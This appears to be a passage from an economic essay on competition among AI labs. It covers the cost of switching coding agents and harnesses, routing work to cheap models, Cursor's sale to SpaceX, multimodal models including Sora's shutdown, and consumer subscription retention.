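Connecting a new model to an existing harness is easy. The hosting company Baseten tells developers who use OpenAI's or Anthropic's API to change three settings: the address that receives requests, the key that identifies the customer, and the name of the model. But the insurer has written instructions for the agent, such as which code libraries to use, and has probably adjusted them to one model's quirks. It also has to rerun old programming jobs to check that the new model does them equally well, and its security staff have to approve sending source code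 to another company.

If the lab owns the harness, the insurer has more to replace when it switches labs. The agent connects to the insurer's bug tracker, code repository and test servers. It keeps notes from earlier sessions, such as that a billing test always fails on the last day of the month. It follows rules about which files it may change and which commands it may run without approval. The programmers have also learned which jobs to give it and how to check its work.

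| Working days needed | New model, same harness | New model and new harness |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting instructions | 20 | 20 |
| Reconnecting tools | 0 | 5 |
| Moving stored notes | 0 | 10 |
| Setting permissions and reviewing security | 10 | 30 |
| Testing the new agent on old jobs | 30 | 30 |
| Time programmers lose while learning | 20 | 200 |
| Total | 80 | 295 |

If a working day costs $1,000, replacing only the model costs $80,000, which the insurer recovers in about six weeks. Replacing the harness as well brings the total to $295,000, which takes about five months to recover. These figures are illustrative, and the result depends mostly on how long programmers take to adjust. If each programmer lost an hour instead of a day, replacing both would cost $120,000.

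When labs overtake one another every few months, a customer using one lab's harness also has a good reason to wait for its own lab to catch up. If the insurer expects its current lab to match the rival's price within four months, switching saves only $240,000, which is enough to justify replacing just the model but not the whole agent.

### What the Model Context Protocol makes portable

Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 as an open standard for connecting AI models to tools and data, and OpenAI and Google adopted it the next year. Before that, developers usually had to write a separate connection for each pairing of a harness and a tool, so five harnesses and 20 tools would need 100 connections. With a shared standard, each harness and each tool needs only one, for a total of 25.

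The agent reaches each tool through a small program called an MCP server. When the agent starts, the harness requests a list of the server's functions, which gives each function's name, a description in plain language, and the format of its inputs. For a bug tracker, one function might be "find open bugs", with a product name as its input. The harness passes this list to the model. When the model outputs a request to use a function, the harness sends the request to the server and returns the result to the model. Nothing in this exchange depends on which lab trained the model.

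In the insurer's case, MCP might cut the work of reconnecting tools from 40 days to five. That would reduce the total work of replacing the agent by only about 11%, from 330 days to 295, because reconnecting tools is a small part of it.

The remaining work is harder to standardise. The insurer still has to give the new harness its own logins to each tool. A different model may also misread a function's description and call the wrong function. Instructions in text files are easy to copy, as are notes that the harness stores as text on the insurer's computers. The insurer can move notes kept on a lab's servers only if the lab provides a way to export them. MCP also doesn't cover the insurer's test results or its programmers' experience.

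Some agents also rely on services that run on the lab's servers. OpenAI's developer documentation lists one that shortens long conversations so that an agent can keep going, and another that runs the code a model writes. A customer that uses these services has to find or build replacements before it leaves.

Customers can also become dependent on an independent harness. *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that developers could still use OpenAI's models in Cursor by entering their own API keys. But a personal key can't reproduce several of Cursor's most convenient features, because they rely on model access that Cursor arranges.

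### The growth of Claude Code and Codex

Businesses have moved quickly to the labs' own coding agents. Menlo Ventures estimates that spending on them rose from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year, while the rest of the coding market grew 2.9-fold to $10 billion. The labs' share rose from less than a quarter to about 71%. These figures combine Claude Code, Codex and any other labs' agents, so they don't show how much each one earns. Codex already had 4 million weekly users when xAI launched its competing agent, Grok Build, according to Ticong's *Elon Musk’s xAI Launches ‘Grok Build,’ a Coding Agent for Developers*.

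This growth shows that many customers preferred the labs' agents, but not that they would struggle to leave. Much of the new spending came from customers who had only recently chosen an agent. If anything, the labs could not have gained so much of the market so quickly if customers of older coding tools had been firmly tied to those tools.

Spending commitments are a clearer tie. Suppose the insurer has promised OpenAI $3 million this year and has used only $2 million by September. If the last $1 million expires in December, the next $1 million of work on OpenAI's models costs the insurer nothing extra, so a rival can't win that work even at half the price. OpenAI loses this advantage when the commitment ends. Contract terms are usually private, so it is hard to tell how many customers are tied this way or for how long.

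Some customers make their commitments to cloud companies instead of labs. In June, OpenAI (2026) announced that customers could pay for Codex with credits they had bought from Oracle, without arranging a new purchase. Selling through cloud companies, as Anthropic also does, helps a lab win customers who would rather not sign another contract. But the cloud company may offer several labs' models on the same bill.

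Anthropic has also become less dependent on any one buyer. Two customers each provided 12% of its revenue in 2025, according to *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026). In the first nine months of 2026, no customer provided more than 10%, and the five largest together provided about 25%.

### Businesses that pay more than one lab

Ramp's data show whether more than 70,000 American businesses stay with one lab. Smaller firms are overrepresented, according to IT之家's *7月美国AI消费* (2026), a Chinese report on the July figures. The May figures below come from Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026), and the October figures come from Kharazian, Ramp's economist.

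| Share of businesses paying | May 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 41% | 43.5% | 44.8% |
| OpenAI | 39% | 39.7% | 40.6% |
| SpaceX's AI business (formerly xAI) | | 4% | 6.3% |

Begeek concludes that business customers are not very loyal and move between labs as models, prices and data rules change. The table alone is weak evidence for that, because Anthropic and OpenAI both gained customers, and OpenAI could have recovered over the summer without Anthropic losing any.

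In October, only 56.8% of Ramp's businesses paid for any AI, yet the shares paying Anthropic and OpenAI add up to 85.4%, so at least 28.6% of all the businesses must have paid both. That is at least 64% of Anthropic's customers and 70% of OpenAI's. Some of them may have a serious contract with one lab and only a few employees' subscriptions with the other. But most of each lab's customers already buy from both, so they can move work between the labs without cancelling anything, and the move won't show up in counts of paying customers.

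Spending can shift much faster than those counts. In July, businesses spent about 25% less on Anthropic's best model, Fable 5, than on OpenAI's cheaper GPT-5.6 Sol, even though more businesses paid Anthropic. July was unusual because Fable 5 had just returned after the government order and its price changed several times. The comparison also leaves out Anthropic's other models.

Newcomers can win customers too. The share of businesses paying for SpaceX's AI rose by 2.2 percentage points in October. Kharazian expects SpaceX to join OpenAI and Anthropic in a three-way race that pushes prices down.

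Customers are harder to move once they have built their own agents on a lab's software. In an August survey of businesses, 52 of the 75 (69%) that used OpenAI's platform for coordinating agents called it their main one, compared with 17 of the 45 (38%) that used Anthropic's (Marshall, 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*). The samples are small, but the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap (roughly 58% to 79% for OpenAI and 25% to 52% for Anthropic), so random error alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

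Anthropic may therefore have more paying customers but a weaker hold on many of them. A company that uses Claude inside another company's platform can replace Claude much as the insurer replaces a model while keeping its harness. Google came second in the survey, though few of Ramp's businesses pay it directly. Of the 162 businesses that named a main platform, 33% chose OpenAI's, 24% Google's and 11% Anthropic's.

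### Trying the cheap model first

A company can also send most of its work to a cheap model and use a frontier model only for the rest. The legal technology company Harvey does this, according to 金融界's *开源模型逼AI巨头打补贴战，OpenAI和Anthropic高估值承压* (2026), a Chinese report on how open-weight models are changing prices. Harvey gives each task to Z.ai's GLM-5.2 first and turns to Fable 5 when the task proves difficult.

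A company that tries a cheap model first and sends only the failed tasks to a frontier model pays an average of c + (1 − q)C per task, where c and C are the cheap and frontier models' costs per task and q is the share of tasks the cheap model completes. In Artificial Analysis's July figures, a task costs 94 cents on Kimi K3 and $2.75 on Fable 5. If Kimi succeeded 70% of the time, the average would be about $1.77, or 36% less than using Fable for everything, and Anthropic would lose 70% of its sales to that customer. The company would save money as long as Kimi succeeded more than about 34% of the time (0.94/2.75).

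The saving depends on catching the cheap model's failures. Suppose the company catches only nine in ten of them, and the frontier model never fails. In that case, 3% of tasks are delivered with wrong answers. The average cost is $1.68, a saving of $1.07 per task, so the arrangement saves money overall only if each missed failure costs less than about $36. A wrong answer in a legal contract could easily cost more than that, so a company like Harvey needs either very good checks or a rule that sends risky work straight to the frontier model.

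Deciding where to send a task can be very cheap. Tunguz mentions Jev, a small model that makes such decisions for 4 cents per million input tokens. At that price, routing a 10,000-token request would cost 0.04 cents.

Routing also changes what a frontier lab can charge for the work it keeps. When the open-weight model fails at a task, the customer can't switch to it for that task, so the price is limited mainly by what other frontier labs charge. A lab could earn a large premium on these tasks if it were the only one able to do them, but OpenAI and Anthropic are so close in capability that often both can.

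Software companies that build on AI seem to have adopted cheap models quickly. 金融界 reports that about half the customers of Hex, which makes data analysis tools, added Kimi to their work within two weeks in July. Ordinary businesses have been slower. Fortune (2026) reports that only 6.1% of Ramp customers that spend on AI paid for a service that runs open-weight and Chinese models in July, up from 4.5% in January. This figure undercounts use of these models, because a business can also reach an open-weight model through an app.

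Labs and other suppliers will give away usage to win or keep a customer. One gave Pylon, a customer support platform, about $1.6 million worth of free tokens and several months of unlimited use, according to 金融界, which takes this as a sign that customers have little loyalty. But switching-cost theory also predicts generous offers when sellers expect to lock customers in later. The deal would be evidence of lock-in only if the supplier could eventually charge Pylon enough to recover what it gave away, and a company that can send its requests elsewhere is unlikely to pay that much.

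### Kimi K3 inside Codex

OpenAI has responded to routing by letting customers do some of it in its own product. On September 30, 2026, Baseten announced that it would be one of the first companies to supply open-weight models through OpenAI's marketplace for businesses. IT之家's *中国大模型首次进入OpenAI企业付费结算体系，Kimi K3接入Codex企业通道* (2026) reports that customers can use Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 in Codex or through one of OpenAI's APIs. Baseten runs the models on servers in the United States and promises not to keep customers' prompts, which removes one reason to avoid Chinese models.

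OpenAI counts the use of Kimi K3 toward a customer's existing spending commitment. TechNode's *Kimi K3 enters OpenAI’s enterprise Codex channel and billing system* (2026) adds that the customer doesn't need a contract with another supplier. The insurer with $1 million left on its commitment could therefore spend that money on Kimi K3. It would still have to buy through OpenAI, but it wouldn't have to use OpenAI's models.

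OpenAI loses some sales of its own tokens this way, but customers keep their notes, permissions and habits in Codex, which make it hard to replace. They can also start using a better OpenAI model as soon as it is released. The arrangement is evidence that OpenAI expects the harness to retain customers better than the model does. It also suggests that some customers were already using open-weight models elsewhere, or threatening to, since OpenAI would otherwise have little reason to offer a cheap substitute.

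OpenAI is also trying to get other companies to build on its harness. In September it launched an Agents API, which 钛媒体's *OpenAI把Codex“拆开卖了”* describes as selling Codex in pieces. A software company that builds its product from those pieces may find it harder to leave OpenAI than one that only buys tokens.

### How Cursor became Grok Build

The programming app Cursor had the position that Codex is now trying to keep. Its owner, Anysphere, let programmers choose among several labs' models inside one harness. Developers picked Cursor partly because it seemed neutral, according to *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build* (Ehsan, 2026).

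Anysphere also trained its own models, and released Composer 2.5 in May 2026. *Composer 2.5 Launches in Grok Build, Targets Coding Market* (Hisokawa, 2026) describes how Anysphere trained it on invented programming tasks, such as rebuilding a feature, and rewarded it when the code passed tests. Anysphere can learn which tasks matter from the many programmers who use its harness, so it could become less dependent on Anthropic without matching Anthropic's models at everything.

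In April 2026, SpaceX, which owns xAI, agreed on a partnership that let it either invest $10 billion in Cursor or buy it for $60 billion. The two companies trained Grok 4.5 together and released it in July, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (2026). SpaceX completed the purchase on August 14. By the end of September, Cursor had brought SpaceX $608 million in revenue, according to 凤凰网's *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026). That is about $4.6 billion a year, so SpaceX paid roughly 13 times Cursor's annualized revenue.

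SpaceX already had a frontier lab and a coding tool, so it was most likely paying for Cursor's users, their data and the harness. When it renamed the Cursor app Grok Build on November 30, it kept Cursor's harness and added it to its own terminal tool, which programmers control by typing commands. AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026) reports that the terminal tool supports models from Anthropic, Google and several open-weight developers.

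That choice bears on whether a model has to run in its own lab's harness to work well. A proper test would run the same jobs with two models in two harnesses. Suppose it gave these success rates:

| | Lab's own harness | Independent harness |
|---|---|---|
| Lab's model | 80% | 70% |
| Rival's model | 69% | 69% |

On a $10 job, the lab's model alone would be worth 10 cents more than the rival's in the independent harness, but the lab's whole agent would be worth $1.10 more than the rival's model in either harness. The lab would do far better selling its agent than selling tokens to someone else's agent. If the top row were 71% and 70% instead, most of that advantage would disappear.

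SpaceX kept a harness designed for many models, and OpenAI opened Codex to Kimi K3. These decisions suggest that mixing models and harnesses works reasonably well. They are weaker evidence than a direct test, because customers might accept slightly worse quality in exchange for a lower price or more choice.

The purchase also gave Cursor's suppliers a reason to leave. *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (Moon, 2026) reported OpenAI's August announcement that it would end Cursor's access on November 12. OpenAI later postponed the cutoff without setting a new date, and its models still worked in Grok Build in early December. Cursor had little to fear from losing OpenAI's models, because its customers made little use of them, but losing Anthropic's would have been much more serious.

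SpaceX now owns the app, so it can steer work toward Grok. Suppose a programmer pays $100 a month and SpaceX passes $60 of that to Anthropic for tokens. If half of the work moves to Grok, SpaceX pays Anthropic $30 and spends $10 running Grok, so it keeps $60 instead of $40. The programmer pays the same and may not notice. When SpaceX launched Grok 4.6, it doubled the usage included in Cursor and Grok Build for a week, according to tbreak. Grok 4.6 scored 69.9% on CursorBench, against 70.5% for Fable 5, although SpaceX owns the company that created the test.

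SpaceX can't push this too far, because programmers who prefer Claude could move to Claude Code if SpaceX made Claude expensive or hard to select. For now, customers seem more closely tied to the company that owns the harness than to the company that supplies the model, provided that at least two good suppliers will sell to the harness owner. Anysphere, though, ended up selling itself to a lab. Companies that train frontier models increasingly own the coding tools too, which leaves fewer independent tools for customers who want the labs to compete for their work.

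### Agents that do the moving

A coding agent can do much of the work of replacing another. Grok Build can import a programmer's settings from Claude Code and continue earlier sessions from Claude Code or Codex, according to 凤凰网. To prepare for leaving a lab, the insurer could also have an agent, even the lab's own, rewrite its instructions, reconnect its tools and reorganise its stored notes.

*Cursor Is Now Grok Build* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a small team of SpaceX engineers, managers and designers used Grok Build's own agents to rewrite Cursor in a few weeks, when SpaceX had expected the job to take several months. That estimate comes from a company promoting the product, and nobody can know how long the work would have taken without the agents. Still, a company that can rewrite a whole app this way should have little trouble converting a few settings files.

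The insurer's gain would be modest. Instructions, tool connections and notes take 35 of its 295 days. If agents did 80% of that work, the total would drop by only 9%, to 267 days. People would still have to do the security review, and programmers would still have to get used to a new tool. Even Cursor's change of name to Grok Build gives customers a small task, because developers who call the agent by typing "@Cursor" have to switch to "@Build" by December 7.

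Testing may become the slowest part of switching to another lab's model. In *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*, Smith (2026) identifies checking the results as the growing bottleneck in software that agents write. An agent can run thousands of old jobs through a new model overnight, but someone has to decide whether the differences in the results matter. A company with good automated tests can switch quickly, while one that relies on its programmers' judgment has to wait for them to gain experience with the new model.

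Agents could weaken the kind of hold Oracle had on its database customers, because they are good at rewriting and testing old programs. Customers depend on the labs much less in this way, and the labs would have to build that dependence while selling a tool that makes it cheaper to leave.

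## Whether image, video and voice models set the labs apart

If image, video and voice models are harder to copy than text models, a lab that makes good ones could keep customers even after its text model loses the lead. A coding agent may help a customer switch to another lab, but it can't produce a video advertisement or handle phone calls. "Multimodal" covers both generating media and understanding them, and these abilities differ greatly in value. A model that can generate a realistic picture of a kitchen may not notice when the cupboards in a photo are upside down.

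### How multimodal models are built

The cheaper method is to join separately trained models. To let a text model read pictures, a developer cuts each picture into small squares and runs them through an image encoder, which turns each square into a list of numbers describing what it shows. A small network then converts these lists into the form the text model uses for words, so the picture works like a few hundred extra words in the prompt.

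Haotian Liu and colleagues built the open model LLaVA-1.5 this way in 2023. It split a 336-by-336-pixel picture into 576 squares of 14 by 14 pixels. Training took only about a day on eight chips because the team started with an image encoder and a text model that anyone could download.

The other method is to train one model on several kinds of data. The developer turns text, pictures and sound into tokens, puts them in a single sequence, and trains the model to predict what comes next. A single model can use details that a chain of models loses, such as tone of voice, which disappears when software turns speech into text. It can also be much faster. ChatGPT's first voice mode passed speech through three models in turn and took an average of 5.4 seconds to reply when it used GPT-4. OpenAI trained GPT-4o, released in May 2024, on text, pictures and sound together, and it replied in about a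 third of a second.

Most video generators and many image generators use diffusion. In training, the developer adds random noise to real pictures and teaches the model to predict the noise. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by the customer's description. A video model does this to many frames together, so that a face stays the same from one frame to the next. If the model compares every part of a clip with every other part, a clip twice as long needs four times as many comparisons, which is one reason video is expensive to make.

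### Video archives and fast replies

Much of the text used to train models is on the public web, but a few companies own the largest collections of video. Google owns YouTube. ByteDance, which makes the Seedance video models, owns the short-video app Douyin, and Kuaishou, which makes Kling, runs a rival app. These companies also know which clips people watch to the end. OpenAI has no comparable archive, although its *Sora 2 is here* (2025) calls learning to train on large-scale video data a major milestone towards models that understand the physical world.

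An archive is probably an advantage, but not an exclusive one. The New York Times reported in 2024 that OpenAI had transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos to train its models. If three or four companies have good archives, they can still undercut one another on price.

Distillation costs more for video than for text. In 2025, OpenAI priced its standard Sora 2 model at 10 cents a second. At that price, a million hours of generated video would cost $360 million, compared with $125,000 for the five billion tokens of text in the earlier example. A follower would need far fewer hours if it used the leader's clips only to refine a model it had already trained, but it would first need to find real footage to train that model.

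The main constraint in live speech is delay. People usually leave about a fifth of a second between one speaker and the next, so a voice model can't stop to reason for a minute. That reduces the premium for a model whose main strength is long reasoning. The need for a fast reply also makes routing harder. Harvey can give a document to a frontier model after a cheap one fails, but a caller would hear the failed answer or have to wait for a second one.

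However, fast replies don't require a frontier lab. In 2024 the French lab Kyutai published the weights of Moshi, a speech model that can reply in about a fifth of a second on a single chip. It contains much less knowledge than a frontier model, but that matters little to a caller who only wants to move an appointment.

### Prices and rivals

A finished picture or clip doesn't tie the customer to the company whose model made it. The customer can edit it in any program and order the next one from another company, usually with the same written description. A film-maker halfway through a series has more reason to stay, because a different model might change the main character's face, but only until the series ends.

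Sellers were already charging similar prices for some media in 2025:

| What the customer bought | Model | List price in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| One picture | Google's Nano Banana | 3.9 cents |
| One picture, medium quality | OpenAI's GPT Image 1 | About 7 cents |
| One second of video | OpenAI's Sora 2 | 10 cents |
| One second of video | ByteDance's Seedance 1.0 Pro | About 10 cents |
| One second of video | Google's Veo 3 Fast | 15 cents |
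| One second of video | Google's Veo 3 | 40 cents |
| One minute of live speech | OpenAI's gpt-realtime | About 5 cents |
| One minute of live speech | xAI's Grok Voice Agent | 5 cents |

OpenAI billed speech by the token, so the price per minute depended on who was talking. A minute of the model's speech cost 7.7 cents and a minute of the caller's cost 1.9 cents, so a call cost 4.8 cents a minute if each spoke half the time. Long calls cost somewhat more because the model reprocesses the conversation. The same quality probably costs less now, since the price of a given level of ability has fallen quickly for text models.

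Open-weight models have come closest to matching the leading labs in image generation. In October 2025 Tencent's HunyuanImage 3.0 took first place on LMArena, a site where people choose between two pictures without knowing which models made them. Google followed in November with Nano Banana Pro, which was much better at diagrams and legible text. Google charged 13.4 cents for a standard picture, more than three times the price of the original Nano Banana. This fits the quality-ladder view, including its claim that labs must keep improving their models to stay ahead. Google seemed to be preparing Nano Banana 2.1 by September 2026, according to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now tell you exactly where you screwed up* (2026).

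The supply of open-weight video models looks less reliable. Alibaba published the weights of Wan 2.2 in July 2025 but sold Wan 2.5, released two months later, only as a service. For customers who want the best video, competition among closed models limits prices more than open weights do. *Sora API終了はいつ？* (AIUU, 2026), a Japanese guide for companies that had built on Sora, lists Google's Veo, Kling and Seedance as replacements, and xAI was also still developing video models. Kling and Seedance are Chinese, so American developers face Chinese competition even without open weights.

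### What became of Sora

OpenAI launched Sora 2 on September 30, 2025, with an app that let people make short videos, put themselves in them and remix one another's clips. Neowin's *OpenAI to shut down Sora app and APIs* cites an estimate of 100,000 downloads on the first day, although users needed an invitation. Monthly downloads peaked at about 3.3 million in November.

Heavy users were a problem almost at once. OpenAI had expected 30 free videos a day to be more than enough, but they weren't, so it started selling extra videos and admitted that the economics were "completely unsustainable", according to Windows Central's *OpenAI shock as firm shuts down popular Sora AI video generation app*. At OpenAI's API price, 30 ten-second clips a day would have cost $900 a month. OpenAI's cost was presumably lower, but advertising or a $20 subscription would have had trouble covering even a small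 part of that.

OpenAI announced on March 24, 2026 that it would close Sora. The app shut on April 26 and the API was due to follow on September 24, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* reported that a deal with Disney had apparently ended as well. Disney had agreed in December to license more than 200 characters to OpenAI and invest $1 billion. Rights like these could have set Sora apart in a way rivals can't copy by training a better model, but they were worth little to OpenAI without a product to use them in.

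OpenAI could have afforded to keep its video model, Sora. Pixelmind AI's *OpenAI Pulls the Plug on Sora* puts the running cost at roughly $1 million a day, though the site gives little support for this figure. Even if it is right, it comes to $365 million a year, less than 1% of the $40 billion a year that OpenAI was taking in by the autumn.

A shortage of chips is a better explanation. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that Sora was using significant computing power while all the frontier labs were short of it, and that OpenAI was prioritizing business products under pressure from Anthropic and Google. Suppose a chip costs $3 an hour and can earn $4 making videos or $10 running coding agents. Video makes a profit of $1 an hour and coding agents make $7, so a lab that can't get more chips would close its video service even though the service is profitable.

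Sora was also losing popularity, according to a report cited in CBS News' *OpenAI pulls the plug on its Sora AI video app*. This is particularly discouraging because Sora had the beginnings of a network effect, the kind of protection Evans says chatbots lack. Each person who joined gave the others someone new to put in their videos, but this didn't keep enough people interested.

Sora's failure is weaker evidence about demand from people who make videos for a living. Kuaishou said that Kling brought in more than $20 million in December 2025, much of it from professional users. OpenAI may also have changed its mind about video, since The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported in October 2026 that the company was planning to bring Sora back. That would make sense if OpenAI now has more chips, or has found customers who will pay more per second of video than Sora's users did.

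### Anthropic's growth without a video model

Anthropic has become one of the two largest frontier labs by revenue while selling little or no image or video generation. Claude can read a photograph or a scanned contract, and can draw a chart by writing code, but Anthropic has no equivalent of Nano Banana or Veo. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Anthropic's annualised revenue at $65 billion in October and OpenAI's at $40 billion. Tunguz puts OpenAI's at about $70 billion, so it isn't clear which lab was ahead. Cloutier and colleagues credit Anthropic's growth to programming and other work by agents. ByteDance, which has one of the strongest video models, earned about $4 billion from AI of all kinds.

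Anthropic's customers can still get images from other companies. An agent preparing a sales presentation could buy five from Google at 3.9 cents each, or about 20 cents in total. If the finished presentation is worth $50, almost all of that value comes from planning and writing it, so Anthropic gives up very little by leaving the images to another company.

Image models may matter more in the consumer market. In March 2025, days after OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT, Altman said the app had gained a million users in an hour. Google said more than 20 million people tried its Gemini app for the first time in the weeks after the release of its Nano Banana image model. A lab that sells advertising or consumer subscriptions can therefore gain from an image model that earns almost nothing per picture. Anthropic has shown that a lab selling mainly to businesses doesn't need one.

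### Understanding pictures

Anthropic does need models that can interpret images. An agent that operates a computer receives a screenshot, decides where to click or what to type, and checks the result in the next screenshot. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model completed 72.6% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, a test of this kind of work, at about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol completed 65.7% at about 75 minutes. OpenAI also changed the Codex harness to make computer use faster, so a customer who ran Astra in another company's harness might not get all of the improvement.

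Epoch AI tested a more physical kind of understanding in September 2026. In *Tenemos un nuevo "benchmark" para la IA*, Pastor (2026) describes how Epoch's researchers assembled three pieces of IKEA furniture, sometimes making mistakes on purpose, and took 60 photographs along the way. A model received a photograph, the official manual, a tool for enlarging parts of the picture and a way to run Python code. It had to decide whether the assembly was correct and, if not, find the mistake. Epoch sometimes kept building after a mistake, so a model couldn't assume that the last visible step was the wrong one.

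The best score rose from 28% in November 2025 to 80% in September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra took the lead. The test used only 60 photographs, so each score has a margin of error of roughly 10 points, far too small to explain the rise. Astra took about three minutes per photograph, which is still too slow for live help, according to gen-ai.news. At that speed, checking a task after each of 20 steps would take an hour.

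Epoch AI found that open-weight models were about seven months behind on this test, compared with an average of four months on its general index earlier in the year. DoNews' *GPT-6 Astra在宜家家具组装测试中达80%准确率* names Kimi K3 as the open-weight model with that lag. The top score rose by about 5 points a month, so a seven-month lag equals around 36 points if progress was steady. By the formula V × (a − b), the best model could then earn a premium of up to $3.60 on an inspection worth $10. The margin of error in a single score equals about two months of progress, so the lag could easily be five months or nine.

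The evidence that closed labs have a technical lead is stronger for spatial understanding than for image generation, where an open-weight model had already reached first place. In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, models draw the floor plans of 50 apartments, each from about 20 photographs. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon did as well as people, scoring 0.586 on a scale where random answers get 0 and perfect ones get 1. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came third, just ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so a lab can train a model to understand space very well without selling an image generator. The open-weight Kimi K3 was 20th out of 34. Customers who need this ability therefore have a poor open-weight substitute, but they can choose among Google, Anthropic and OpenAI.

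Video is harder to understand than photographs because a model has to follow objects as they move. *Flat-Pack Bench* (Chetan, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tests models on real furniture-assembly videos, asking for instance which of several connections happened first or which part in one frame is the same as a part in another. It found gaps in models' ability to reason about events over time. A repair assistant that watches through a phone camera would need this ability and would also have to answer quickly.

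### Robots

Robots need to understand what they see and act on it. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines results from many tests of robot control and reports that general language models now hold the top two places, ahead of every system designed for robots. It attributes most of the recent acceleration to GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Playground has followed five of the tests since January 2025. In August 2026 the best system could do a quarter of the tasks in those five tests reliably, meaning in at least four out of five attempts. By November the figure was 43%.

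Playground evaluates robot models for customers, so it benefits from interest in the subject. Three months is also a short time from which to project a trend. Playground also found that robots are still slow, most tasks on real robots remain unsolved, and the most capable systems cost the most to run. For now, high cost and slow replies will keep frontier models out of many jobs that a simpler controller can do.

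If those problems shrink, OpenAI and Anthropic could sell to robot makers without building robots or a video service. Anthropic would again be competing without a media generator. OpenAI moved its Sora research team to simulating the physical world for robotics, according to CBS News. But robot makers might find it easy to change labs. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), a model practises each of ten household and industrial tasks five times in a simulation, then attempts them in new rooms with different lighting. It can keep only the notes and code it wrote during practice. A robot's owner could give those files to another lab's model, which might have to change some of the code but wouldn't have to start from nothing.

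## Whether a wide range of products protects a lab

A lab that puts one model into many products can spread its training cost over more customers, and some of those products may keep earning money when tokens become cheap. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta have made very different bets on how many products they need.

OpenAI has the most popular assistant. Its head of consumer products, Adam Fry, said on November 2 that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, 200 million more than two months earlier (新浪网, *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据：周活跃用户达12亿，两个月新增2亿*, 2026). Google's Gemini app gained 350 million users in a year and passed a billion in October (Rijo, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, 2026), but Google counts monthly users, not weekly ones. Claude has about a fourteenth as many monthly mobile users as ChatGPT, according to a report for Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) (Moore, *The Top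 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps*, 2026).

| | Reach among consumers | Revenue per quarter | Main source of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.2 billion weekly users | About $10 billion | Subscriptions and business customers |
| Google's parent, Alphabet | 1 billion monthly users of the Gemini app | $127.6 billion | Advertising |
| Anthropic | Small | $16.8 billion | Business customers |
| Meta | More than 3.5 billion daily users of its social apps | About $50 billion (2025 average) | Advertising |

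Patience reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue in October was closer to $50 billion than to the $70 billion Tunguz gave. Anthropic was therefore ahead, despite having a far smaller audience.

### ChatGPT's lead among consumers

ChatGPT had about 61 billion web and app sessions in September, more than 81% of the total for six chatbots, according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026). In June, Hale's *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (2026) had reported a much lower share. The share depends heavily on whether one counts sessions or users. Someone who opens ChatGPT nine times and Gemini once gives ChatGPT 90% of the sessions but only half of the users.

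Figures that use the same measure over time are more informative. This table shows how many times larger ChatGPT was than its rivals. The January traffic figures come from AI Productivity's *a16z's March 2026 AI App Rankings* (2026), the January subscriber figures from a16z, and the August figures from Moore.

| ChatGPT's lead over | January 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, web visits | 2.7 times | About 2 times |
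| Gemini, mobile users | 2.5 times | 2.5 times |
| Gemini, US paid subscribers | 4 times | About 3 times |
| Claude, US paid subscribers | 8 times | About 3 times |

ChatGPT lost much more of its lead among paying users than among free users. Google moved some existing subscribers onto its AI plan during this period, which makes Gemini's gain look bigger than it was. But Claude's gain was real, and Anthropic made it without a huge free audience.

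### Who pays, and for how long

The best evidence on loyalty comes from *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026), which uses US credit and debit card data covering 174 million consumers. In April 2026, only 2.9% of them paid for a service from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI; 2.4% paid OpenAI and 0.5% paid Anthropic. Nearly all of these customers were on plans costing $30 a month or less.

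Many consumers who start paying for AI stop within a year. 凤凰网's *哈佛研究：美国仅2.9%消费者为AI付费，ChatGPT等一年留存率暴跌超5成* (2026) reports retention figures for each company from a Harvard study. Of OpenAI's customers, 77% were still paying a month after their first payment, and about 45% after a year. The one-year figures were about 33% for xAI, 30% for Anthropic and 25% for Google, compared with close to 70% for Netflix and Spotify.

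OpenAI's two figures suggest that many of the people who left were only trying ChatGPT out. Almost a quarter of subscribers stopped paying in the first month, but after that an average of only about 5% of those remaining left each month (0.77 × 0.952¹¹ ≈ 0.45). Even so, for every 100 subscribers it starts the year with, OpenAI has to replace or win back 55 to keep its total from falling.

An earlier measurement is much more favorable to the labs. At the end of 2025, a16z (2025) put one-year retention of paying users at 68% for ChatGPT and 57% for Gemini, using recent subscribers in a different data set. Card records can miscount subscribers as having quit when they start paying through an app store or an employer. Nordqvist (2026), in *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*, also points out that Egan and colleagues' main analysis uses only the 82 million consumers who made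 enough card payments, and that one of the economists is a paid consultant to Fiserv, which supplied the data. The comparison with Netflix is more reliable than the 45% because the same problems should affect both companies.

Customers who leave often go to whichever lab has just improved its model. When OpenAI or Anthropic released a stronger model, the share of users who switched to it or resubscribed rose by about 25% that month, 凤凰网 reports. This supports the view that labs earn money by staying ahead, and it suggests that a lab with many features may still lose subscribers while its model is behind.

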